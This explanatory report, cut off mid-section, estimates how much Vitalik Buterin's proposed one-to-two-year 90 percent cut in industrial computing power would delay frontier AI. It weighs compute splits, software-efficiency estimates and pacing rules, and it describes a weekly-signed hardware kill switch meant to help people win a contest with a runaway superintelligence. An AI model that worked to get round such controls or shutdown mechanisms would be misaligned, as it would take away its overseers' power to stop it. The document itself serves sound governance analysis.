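# How much a one-to-two-year, 90 percent cut in computing power would delay frontier AI

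## What is the proposed cut, and what would count as a delay?

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence systems of the day, which a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. Compute is the computing power of the specialised chips they use, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in numbers of a standard chip. A developer with more compute can train larger models, test more ideas and serve more customers. Chips, unlike ideas, are physical objects in large buildings, so people who want to slow AI often propose limiting compute.

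In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed in *d/acc* (Buterin 2025) that the world develop the ability to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. The ability would go unused until then. Two years with a tenth of the chips could set developers back by almost two years or by much less, depending on how much of their progress comes from chips and how much from better ideas.

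### A switch for emergencies

D/acc is a programme that Buterin had begun to set out a year earlier. It aims to speed up technology while favouring the kinds that help defenders more than attackers and that spread power. The objection he found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that defensive technology might be enough given half a century, but that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, looked about six years off, so somebody also had to slow the dangerous work down.

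He proposed the compute cut in response to them, as a second choice. He would start with legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI that does damage, and go further only if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular". He was wary of ordinary regulation. California's bill SB-1047 based its main threshold on training cost, and cheap models such as DeepSeek v3 soon made that threshold look outdated. He also thought militaries were the most likely source of a disaster, and governments tend to exempt their own militaries from regulation.

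He would use the switch if there were warning signs that near-superintelligent AI had begun to do things that risk catastrophic damage. Until then, he argued, having the switch would do developers little harm. He limited it to industrial-scale hardware because covering the last few percent of computing power would require kill switches in consumer laptops and draconian measures against small countries. Each industrial AI machine would carry a trusted chip that lets it run only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, sign an approval every week. The signatures would not be specific to any device, so the signers could not stop everyone else's machines and keep one army's running.

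Because that switch stops either every equipped machine or none, it shuts down the data centres completely instead of taking 90 percent from each developer. The remaining 1 to 10 percent of computing power is in laptops, small installations and machines without the chip. Rodriguez and Cox, in their notes on an interview about *AI 2040: Plan A* (a proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported), put the share of AI-relevant compute in large data centres at about 99 percent. If they are right, a 99 percent cut switches off all of those data centres, while a 90 percent cut could leave them running at about 9 percent of capacity. A frontier developer with no data centres more or less stops. The harder question, and the one worth estimating, is what happens when each developer keeps about a tenth of its computing power.

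Buterin wanted the switch partly to buy time. He rated a year of "wartime mode" as easily worth a hundred years of complacent work, so he must have meant "understated" when he wrote that the value of one to two years "should not be overstated". He also argued that, because the quality of AI depends heavily on compute, a ten- to hundredfold cut could decide whether people win or lose a fast contest with a runaway superintelligence. This second argument concerns AI already running on the chips, and it would hold even if the cut delayed the next model by only a week.

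He called liability and the hardware switch "temporary stopgaps", because a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. He thought the extra time was worth having only if people used it to build more lasting protections, such as defences against hacking, engineered plagues and mass manipulation.

### What Buterin has proposed since

In December 2025, US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the construction of large AI data centres. Buterin returned to the idea in his reply on X, saying that a "pause button" for a more dangerous moment would be more useful than slowing down now, according to Asianet Newsable. The press treated the reply as a rebuff, but Asianet Newsable also reported that he acknowledged limits on the largest sites could slow AI in a safer way without holding back smaller projects.

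By late February 2026 he had moved closer to the opponents of data centres. Coinlive relayed a post in which he described limits on industrial hardware as a practical, non-dystopian way to delay AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board). He thought a 10- to 100-fold cut was feasible in a static world, and that the same restriction could amount to a 100- to 10,000-fold cut relative to a future in which chip design keeps advancing. Any estimate of delay depends on which baseline is used. If the world's compute would otherwise have doubled in a year, holding it at 10 percent of today's level would leave developers with 5 percent of what they would have had by the end of that year.

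Buterin most recently restated his view on 8 November 2026, days after voters in ten states had decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 28 of which would limit building. According to Frances (2026) in *Crypto Bubble Check*, he argued that because algorithms improve, today's data centres will do in four years, "probably sooner", what bigger ones could do in two. He saw this short delay as a point in favour of the restrictions. The world would get extra time to strengthen its defences against cyberattacks and biological risks, and science would lose little, because much besides AI holds research back.

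This is in some tension with the 2025 essay, in which AI quality depends so heavily on compute that taking compute away could decide a war. Here, better algorithms make up for missing data centres within a couple of years. Both can be true, because stopping new construction is a far weaker measure than a tenfold cut in compute. But the more easily better algorithms can replace chips, the less any limit on chips will delay AI. However, algorithms might improve more slowly if researchers had only a tenth of the chips to test them on.

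### Why the question is live

A letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, summarise the essay as a call for the industry to deliberately slow capability development until safety research can catch up. The slowdown he wanted would provide "an extra year or two", about as long as Buterin's cut would last.

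Amodei proposed a quite different route there, starting with independent evaluators inside the companies, then coordination among laboratories in democratic countries, and eventually some international arrangement that includes China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him, while President Trump refused, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development.

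Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its proposals for legislation, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar and Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Buterin's proposed cut is much harsher than anything Amodei supports, but unlike a ban, it has an end date.

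### Compute, software and capability

Training fits a model to data. It starts with pretraining on a very large amount of text and other material and continues with post-training, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Inference is running the trained model, for customers or for the developer's own work. Experiments are runs, many of them small, that researchers use to test ideas for better algorithms.

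All of these compete for the same chips, and serving customers may not take the largest share. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown for one company, in which 64 percent of compute goes to research that makes models more capable and 19 percent to serving customers. The rest is used for safeguards and other research or sits idle.

Chips are only half of the story. Software efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from each unit of training compute, and it rises as algorithms and data improve. Multiplying the two gives effective compute, a common proxy for capability:

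effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

If a developer loses 90 percent of its training compute but doubles its software efficiency, it has 0.1 × 2, or one fifth, of its former effective compute. Once its software is ten times as efficient as it was before the cut, it can train a model about as good as its previous best on its remaining chips.

Two measures of capability come up often. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results on many tests into a single score.

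### Cuts, freezes, bans and pauses

People use the word "pause" for measures that would do quite different things to a developer.

A cut removes chips that are already in use. Training, experiments and inference must share what remains, which hurts both research and the products that run on inference.

A freeze stops growth in computing power without reducing what developers already have. Bernie Sanders's Senate office presented a bill of this type in March 2026, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until further legislation was in place.

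A ban on training forbids large training runs but lets data centres keep operating, so companies could still sell access to their existing models. Unless the ban also covered experiments, researchers could use the idle training chips to develop better algorithms. New chips would also keep arriving during the ban.

Amodei says Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It kept its chips, and one company's pause does not oblige its rivals to wait.

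Larsen and Dean propose another measure, which would redirect compute instead of removing it. Auditors would verify how each company uses its chips, and a cap would limit the share used for capabilities research to, for instance, 15 percent. If the share started at 64 percent, as in their illustration, the cap would cut compute for that research a little more than fourfold. Larsen and Dean, who advocate the policy, roughly estimate that such a cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a runaway phase in which AI systems improve their successors, by a year. They think a year is most likely not enough.

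### Slowdown factor and delay

The slowdown factor is how many times longer it takes to get from one level of capability to another with less compute. The delay is how much later a given capability arrives. If a cut makes progress six times slower, a year under the cut yields as much progress as two normal months, a loss of ten months.

In general, if a cut lasts T months and the slowdown factor is s, developers make T/s months of normal progress during it, and

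delay = T × (1 − 1/s)

provided that progress returns to its old speed on the day the cut ends.

| Slowdown factor | Delay from a one-year cut | Delay from a two-year cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 10 | 10.8 months | 21.6 months |
| 100 | 11.9 months | 23.8 months |

Going from a sixfold to a hundredfold slowdown adds less than two months to the delay from a one-year cut. Once a cut is severe, making it longer adds far more delay than making it deeper. This is one reason why it matters whether a 90 percent cut slows progress twofold or sixfold, and matters less whether a 99 percent cut would be worse. Buterin's remark about data centres fits the same formula. Taking four years to do two years of work is a slowdown factor of 2, which gives a delay of two years.

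The cut delays near milestones less than distant ones. Suppose developers are one month away from a capability when the cut begins. At one sixth of normal speed, they need six months to reach it, so it arrives five months late. If they are three months away, they make two months' worth of progress during the year-long cut and the last month's worth afterwards, so the capability arrives ten months late. Anything further off is also ten months late.

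The proviso in the formula matters a lot. If developers progress faster after the cut than before it, because chips or untested ideas have piled up, the delay shrinks. If investors have left and chip factories have closed, the delay could exceed the length of the cut.

At the current pace, frontier AI improves a lot in ten months. *Time Horizon 1.1*, by the evaluation organisation METR (January 2026), found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), put the doubling time at 4.2 months, using METR's stricter horizon, which requires success on 80 percent of attempts. Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If horizons double every four months, they double two and a half times in ten months. After a one-year cut with a slowdown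 factor of 6, the best model would then manage tasks between a fifth and a sixth as long as the best model would have managed without the cut.

That speed has become harder to measure, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable and the leading models reached that range in the spring of 2026. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that by early December OpenAI had published a different measure, the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and OpenAI suggests that tracking it could help the industry pace itself.

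## Which uses of compute would shrink, and by how much?

A developer that loses 90 percent of its chips can choose how to divide the loss between research and serving customers, so research need not shrink by 90 percent. Chips that served customers last week can run experiments this week. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes the filing's description of the company's chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

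A developer that uses 60 of its 100 units of compute for research and 40 to serve customers would have 10 units left after a 90 percent cut.

| What the developer does with its 10 units | Research | Customers | Fall in research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everything to research | 10 | 0 | 6-fold |
| Keeps the old split | 6 | 4 | 10-fold |
| Must give 70 percent to customers | 3 | 7 | 20-fold |

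If research had a share r of compute before the cut and has a share r′ afterwards, research compute falls by a factor of 10 × r/r′. A developer that used more of its compute to serve customers can therefore do more to protect research. One that had split its compute evenly between research and customers could limit the fall to fivefold by no longer serving customers, but one that had given research 90 percent could only limit it to ninefold. For a 99 percent cut, every factor in the table is ten times larger.

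These are falls in compute. Progress itself would probably slow by less, because researchers can make up for some of the missing chips.

### How developers divide their compute now

The newest figures are for Anthropic, which spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27 percent of this went to serving paying customers. At least 66 percent went to training, research and the company's own use of its model, Claude. Up to 7 percent went to free public access. A year earlier, paying customers accounted for up to 44 percent and research for a little over half.

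Anthropic does not publish this split, and the outlet worked it out from accounting categories. The figures are also in dollars, and the price of compute varies. They may already be out of date. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs for January to September at $18.8 billion, which leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter, more than for the first two combined. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $5.0 billion of compute in that quarter came under short-term commitments, which cost the company significantly more than its multi-year contracts. Anthropic buys such compute when demand exceeds its capacity, so the customers' share may well have risen over the summer.

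Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) concludes that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and customers, after giving research the larger share in 2024. The dollar figures show a similar shift. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's cloud spending at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's figures for research and development are about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, or 74 percent and 55 percent of those totals. The underlying numbers come largely from press reports.

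A 60/40 split between research and other uses is a reasonable middle estimate, since research takes half of OpenAI's compute and two thirds of Anthropic's. The split changes over time, though. OpenAI's research share fell by almost twenty percentage points in a year, and Anthropic's later rose by about fifteen.

### Experiments, final training runs and AI agents

Most research compute goes to work other than the final training runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute spending in stock market documents. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each released model's final training run from the number of operations it took, assumptions about how busy the chips were, and rental prices. Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent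 of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training material that models generate), basic research and models that were never released.

The sample is only three companies, and the MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model. Denain and Wu also warn that they measured spending, not operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. A developer short of chips might be able to use some of that idle time.

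In the example, a developer like OpenAI would spend about 6 of its 60 research units on final training runs. If it gave all 10 remaining units to research, it could keep training models of the old size, but it would have only 4 units for all other research, down from 54, a more than thirteenfold fall. A developer with MiniMax's proportions would need almost 14 units for its final runs, so it could not repeat them even with all 10. Developers would therefore also have to choose between training large models now and running experiments that lead to better algorithms later, a choice that the "sixfold" in the table does not show.

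Developers also use AI agents, copies of a model that carry out research tasks with little supervision. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that the leading company in 2027 will use 35 percent of its compute for experiments, 20 percent for generating synthetic data and only 5 to 10 percent for running the AI researchers themselves. Anthropic's accounts can't be used to check this, because the estimate for research includes all internal use of Claude. If the forecast is about right, a 90 percent cut would leave 10 of every 100 units of compute, and running the same agents would take 5 to 10 of them, leaving half or less for experiments and everything else.

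### What companies and governments would choose

Serving customers is very profitable. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve paying customers, so it earned almost seven dollars of revenue for each dollar of that compute. According to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026), 83 percent of the revenue depended on how much customers used the models, and little came from regular subscriptions. If Anthropic stopped serving customers, most of that income would stop at once.

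Anthropic would probably still have to pay its bills. Rijo reports that it has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. CNN Chile adds that $69.8 billion of this falls due within twelve months of the end of September 2026. Under its contracts with Google and Amazon, Anthropic owes a minimum whether or not it uses the chips, though courts might have to decide whether that still applies when a government has ordered the chips turned off. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could probably get through one year without customers, but a second looks doubtful.

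A developer could keep much of its revenue without keeping all its old customers. Compute would be extremely scarce, so prices would rise, and the developer could sell to whoever paid most. Four units of compute might bring in much more than a tenth of what 40 used to.

Companies have moved compute both from research to customers and from customers to research. *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* (2026), from the investment newsletter UncoverAlpha, reports that OpenAI borrowed capacity from its research division during a brief surge in March 2025, when a craze for AI-generated images brought ChatGPT a million new users in an hour. Over the following year, Anthropic increased the share it gave to research, even though it says that customers wanted more compute than it had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's plan as "closing the loop", or having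 AI improve its own successors, and notes its claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. A global cut would not remove that fear, because a company that kept serving customers could expect to fall behind one that put all its compute into research.

Left to themselves, frontier developers would probably favour research, and their research compute would fall sixfold to tenfold. The sixfold figure assumes that they could move all their remaining compute to research, but some of it may be out of reach. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude on their own platforms, and a developer may not control the compute used for such sales. Epoch AI estimates that these sales used about a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025. If a tenth of the remaining compute were out of reach, the sixfold fall would become about 6.7-fold.

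This assumes that every developer keeps a tenth of its compute, which a cut in the world's total compute would not guarantee. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so they could rent a larger share of those that remained. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If the owners of the last 10 percent rented all of it to OpenAI, it would lose at most a third of its compute. The five largest developers together used about three and a half times as much as OpenAI, so if they got every remaining chip, their compute would fall about three and a half- to fivefold instead of tenfold. A cut meant to slow frontier research therefore has to limit each developer's compute separately.

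Governments would have other priorities. Hospitals, public agencies and cybersecurity teams would want to keep the AI they had come to depend on, and a government that had agreed to the cut because AI research looked dangerous would have little reason to protect that research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, suggests a milder measure. If automated AI research crossed a set risk threshold, the government would offer incentives to move compute and talent away from it, for instance towards inference and new applications. If governments controlled the split after a 90 percent cut, the twentyfold fall would be more likely than the sixfold one.

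### Rules that steer compute without removing chips

A government could also restrict research while every chip keeps running. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 in response to the open letter on pacing a week earlier, sets out such rules. Each frontier company would have to spend at least, for example, 70 percent of its compute on inference for external customers and 25 percent on safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable, including training, experiments and AI agents. In an emergency, the government could raise the minimum for external inference to 100 percent. Companies would then have to leave unsold compute idle, which amounts to a full pause in training.

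If the developer with 100 units had been using all 60 of its research units for more capable models, the two floors would leave it 5 units for that purpose. The project assumes that safety research would also advance capabilities, by as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so 10 units is a fairer figure. That is the same sixfold fall as under a 90 percent cut in which the developer stops serving customers, but here customers get 70 units instead of none. If a government applied both floors on top of the cut, the equivalent of 1 unit would remain, a sixtyfold fall.

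The safety floor relies heavily on publication, because a lot of research advances both safety and capabilities, and a regulator would struggle to tell the two apart. If a company has to publish its results and most of its code, competitors can use any advance in capabilities that it funds. But a company that must publish everything may keep its best algorithms out of its safety experiments, which would make them less informative about the systems that matter. The project would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design. It would start the floor at about 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it as the rules proved effective.

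The project lists several ways around its own rules. Companies could generate large amounts of training data before a pause and use it afterwards. Human researchers would keep making inference more efficient, so the same chips would do more work. Inference efficiency is already improving quickly. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost per task by about 40 percent, partly through better efficiency.

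A company could also get training help from its customers. An outside firm might buy inference, use it to generate practice problems or run the many attempts that reinforcement learning needs, and sell the graded results back. Or the company could train on its records of what customers did. The project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data, and auditors inside the companies would check compliance. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that much depends on whether inference compute serves outside users or feeds training inside the laboratory. Both look like inference, so a floor has to specify who the customer is and what happens to the output.

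These loopholes would matter less during a 90 percent cut. Customers would have far fewer chips to work with, and companies might have little time to stockpile data if governments used the switch soon after a warning. With more notice, a company could make a year's supply of synthetic data before the cut and then spend its remaining chips on other things. In the AI 2027 forecast, synthetic data takes a fifth of the leading company's compute.

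Floors look better than a cut because they restrict research as much while keeping most users' services running, but they require more trust. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose a simple version on its own companies with almost no preparation. A commenter on the project's post disputes this, arguing that no US statute mentions compute allocation, so the government would have to rely on the Defense Production Act or on emergency economic powers, which the Supreme Court recently narrowed. Between countries that do not trust one another, the project expects that an unprepared pause might require each to shut down most of its AI chips for a while. Buterin's cut would then be the remaining option if nobody had built the means to verify a subtler restriction. In the project's model, a constant floor also produces most of its delay at fairly low capability levels, before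 the period when extra time would be most useful.

### If the world keeps building chips

The calculations so far assume that the 10 remaining units stay at 10. They would grow if chip production continued and the rule were that 90 percent of all chips, including new ones, must stay off. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If each developer's total, including the chips that are off, only triples every year, the 10 units grow to 30 after one year and 90 after two. A developer that used all of them for research would be back at its original 60 research units after about 20 months, with the cut still in force. One that had to use 70 percent to serve customers would have 27 research units after two years, a little under half of its original 60.

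Both would still have only a tenth of the total compute they would have had without the cut, but research would again have at least as many chips as it did when the cut began.

If the rule instead fixes the number of chips at a tenth of the original stock, the developer stays at 10 units throughout, which by the end of the second year is one ninetieth of what it would have had. The same "90 percent cut" can therefore end as a tenfold or a ninetyfold reduction, depending on how the agreement defines it. Chip production would probably slow, because few buyers would pay for chips they have to leave switched off. A government that wants the restriction to remain effective in its second year would still do better to cap the number of chips than to rely on a percentage.

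## How many years of progress is a tenfold cut worth on the simplest reckoning?

The quickest way to convert a tenfold cut into time is to ask how long developers normally take to increase their training compute tenfold. If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, the answer is

years = log 10 ÷ log g

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 1.4 years. A developer that lost 90 percent of its chips and spread the loss evenly across its work could train models with as much compute as it was using 17 months earlier. Losing 99 percent would set it back almost three years.

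Fivefold annual growth is a solid figure for the past. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found growth of four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024, and Epoch AI gives its newer estimate a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold. Across that range, a tenfold cut is worth 1.3 to 1.7 years. The fivefold figure is a weaker guide to the next few years. Using spending figures from mid-2025, Epoch AI expected developers to keep up the pace for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. After that, training runs can grow only as fast as the chip supply, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If training runs slowed to that pace, a tenfold cut would be worth 2.5 years.

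### How long software takes to make up the loss

Developers can also recover by improving their software. Software efficiency must rise tenfold to make up for a tenfold cut, so the same formula applies, with g as the yearly growth in software efficiency. Estimates of that growth differ widely, partly because researchers have measured different things.

The best-known estimate is that the compute needed for a given quality of text prediction halves about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold reduction a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which gathered results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. The paper fitted a formula in which a model predicts text better as its size and training data grow, and each unit of size and data counts for more every year. At threefold a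 year, developers would need 2.1 years to make up for a tenfold cut. The conference version gives the halving time a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months, which implies a range of seven months to six years.

That study covers only pretraining and leaves out the newer training that teaches models to reason through a problem before answering. Every model that advanced the frontier in the year after October 2024 had gone through this newer training. The study also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. According to Epoch AI's review essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Parker Whitfill of MIT has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction and that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

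A sixfold estimate came out in December 2025, when Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. This is the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the software. To find k, they needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe. Only three families had enough data, all of them from Meta's Llama series. They put k at 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. Making up for a tenfold cut would then take 1.3 years.

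The estimate of k rests on only twelve models, and the result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models alone would give fourfold a year and the Llama 3.1 models twentyfold, while the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. When the team followed the models with the best software at each date, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

The same equation implies that a new model trained on a tenth of the compute with the same software would score k × ln 10, or 0.39 points, lower. That drop is about the size of the gap between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5, which are 0.37 points apart. Since the frontier has been rising by 0.55 points a year, the model would be a little over eight months behind. Ho and colleagues also fitted a rough conversion from capability to time horizon, which implies that the model would manage tasks about a quarter as long as one trained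 on the full compute.

Eight months is much less than the 1.4 years from the first conversion, which counts only growth in compute. Developers take 1.4 years to increase their training compute tenfold, but their software also improves in that time, so they make more progress than the extra chips alone would give them.

### Why the fastest estimates do not apply to the frontier

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The team scored models from 2023 to 2025 by their average on ten benchmarks. At each level of capability, it drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the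 lines. At these rates, software would make up for a tenfold cut in seven to ten months.

The lines for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, so the precise numbers are not very reliable. MIRI's own estimate is about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 200-fold. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that the result was driven by Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, two models whose developers had been unusually wasteful with compute. A rerun without them lowered the result from 60-fold to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim.

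One of MIRI's checks compares two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher, although Alibaba trained it with about a tenth of the compute.

But by then other developers had long since built stronger models than either. MIRI measured catch-up, or how quickly the compute needed to reach an already achieved level of capability falls. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a large part of the reason it falls. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. That 3 percent doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher. A developer that has never trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations can use distillation to reproduce its best model with much less compute, but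 not to surpass it, because it has no better teacher.

Followers have other advantages, since they know that the goal is achievable and often know something about how the leader achieved it. The measurements also make newer models look better than they are, because developers tune them to the benchmarks and because reasoning models use extra compute when they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. Under a global cut, a frontier developer could use catch-up progress to rebuild its existing models with less compute, which would help it serve customers. But to reach the next level of capability, it would depend on the slower rates.

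In the Epoch AI essay, Ho, the first author of both the 2024 and 2025 studies, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

| Estimate | What the rate describes | Growth in software efficiency per year | Time to make up for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 2.1 years |
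| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models at the frontier of capability | 6× | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI's essay | Best guess for all training | 10× | 1 year |
| MIRI | Reaching a known level more cheaply | 16× to 60× | 0.8 to 0.6 years |

### Developers would keep the models they have

All these conversions treat the cut as if developers had only ever owned a tenth of their chips. But on the first day, each developer would still have its best model and could go on using it. The rate at which it could use compute for new training would fall tenfold. A training run that used to take three months would take thirty, or the developer could do one a tenth of the size in three.

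One way to correct for this is to add up all the training compute a developer has ever used and assume the cut slows only the additions. If the total normally grows fivefold a year, a tenth of the usual compute adds only about 16 percent in the first year, so progress would continue at roughly the speed of software alone. That is a little over half the normal speed if software efficiency grows sixfold a year (log 6 ÷ log 30), and about 40 percent if it grows threefold.

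Multiplying the whole compute total by today's software efficiency makes the slowdown look too mild, as a LessWrong post on takeoff (a period of very rapid AI progress) with 10× less compute explains. That calculation credits old training runs with algorithms that didn't exist yet. To benefit from a better algorithm, a developer has to spend compute on training with it, and after the cut it can do so at only a tenth of the old rate.

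At the other extreme, suppose the developer can't build on earlier training and must train every new model from scratch on a tenth of the compute. Its best existing model then remains its best until software efficiency has risen tenfold. At sixfold a year, that takes about 15 months, longer than a one-year cut lasts.

For each assumption, the table shows how many months behind its normal path a developer would be when the cut ends. The normal path combines fivefold growth in compute with the software growth in the first column.

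| Software growth per year | One-year cut, old training counts in full | One-year cut, every model starts from scratch | Two-year cut, old training counts in full | Two-year cut, every model starts from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7 months | 12 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| 6× | 6 months | 12 months | 11 months | 19 months |
| 10× | 5 months | 12 months | 10 months | 17 months |

Developers would probably fall somewhere between the two assumptions, because they can keep training their existing models. The assumption about old training matters more here than the estimate of software progress. After a two-year cut, changing that assumption shifts the result by seven to ten months, while tripling the rate of software growth shifts it by four to seven.

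### Software might not improve at the old pace

Every number so far is based on the assumption that software would improve just as fast with a tenth of the compute, but researchers would have far fewer chips for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. They estimate that past algorithmic progress was about 3.5-fold a year, and in their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons.

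New ideas may also be worth less on smaller training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at different amounts of training compute. According to Epoch AI's essay, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer also accounted for 72 percent of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute. If most software progress comes from a few changes like this one, part of what the estimates count as better software came from growing compute, and that part would stop when compute stopped growing.

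The essay uses this evidence to estimate progress at about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10²³ operations. At that rate, making up for a tenfold cut would take almost three years. The estimate is shaky because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so the researchers extrapolated across five orders of magnitude, and because they did not test post-training improvements.

Ho also argues that much of the measured progress comes from better data. Tenfold progress a year would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and he doubts that changes in algorithms can explain a gain that large. Developers now spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. People can write and check some of that material without many chips, so a cut might slow this part of software progress less than the search for new algorithms.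 But generating synthetic data takes a lot of inference.

Excluding the catch-up figures, most central estimates of a tenfold cut fall between one and two years of progress, with almost three at the slow end. Buterin's cut would last at most two years, so software could plausibly make up for the lost chips by the time they came back. These estimates make it hard to believe that better algorithms would cancel the cut within weeks or that the cut would set AI back by a decade. The conversions are too crude to show whether a two-year cut would delay AI by one year or nearly two.

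## Would algorithmic research slow down as well?

Algorithmic research would almost certainly slow down too, because researchers would have far fewer chips to test ideas on. Software that improves sixfold a year would make up for a tenfold cut in 1.3 years. At half its normal speed, it would take 2.6 years, by which time Buterin's one-to-two-year cut would be over.

### What software progress depends on

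Economists describe research with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply one to AI companies. Rearranged slightly, it is:

growth rate of software efficiency = θ × (research effort)^λ ÷ A^β

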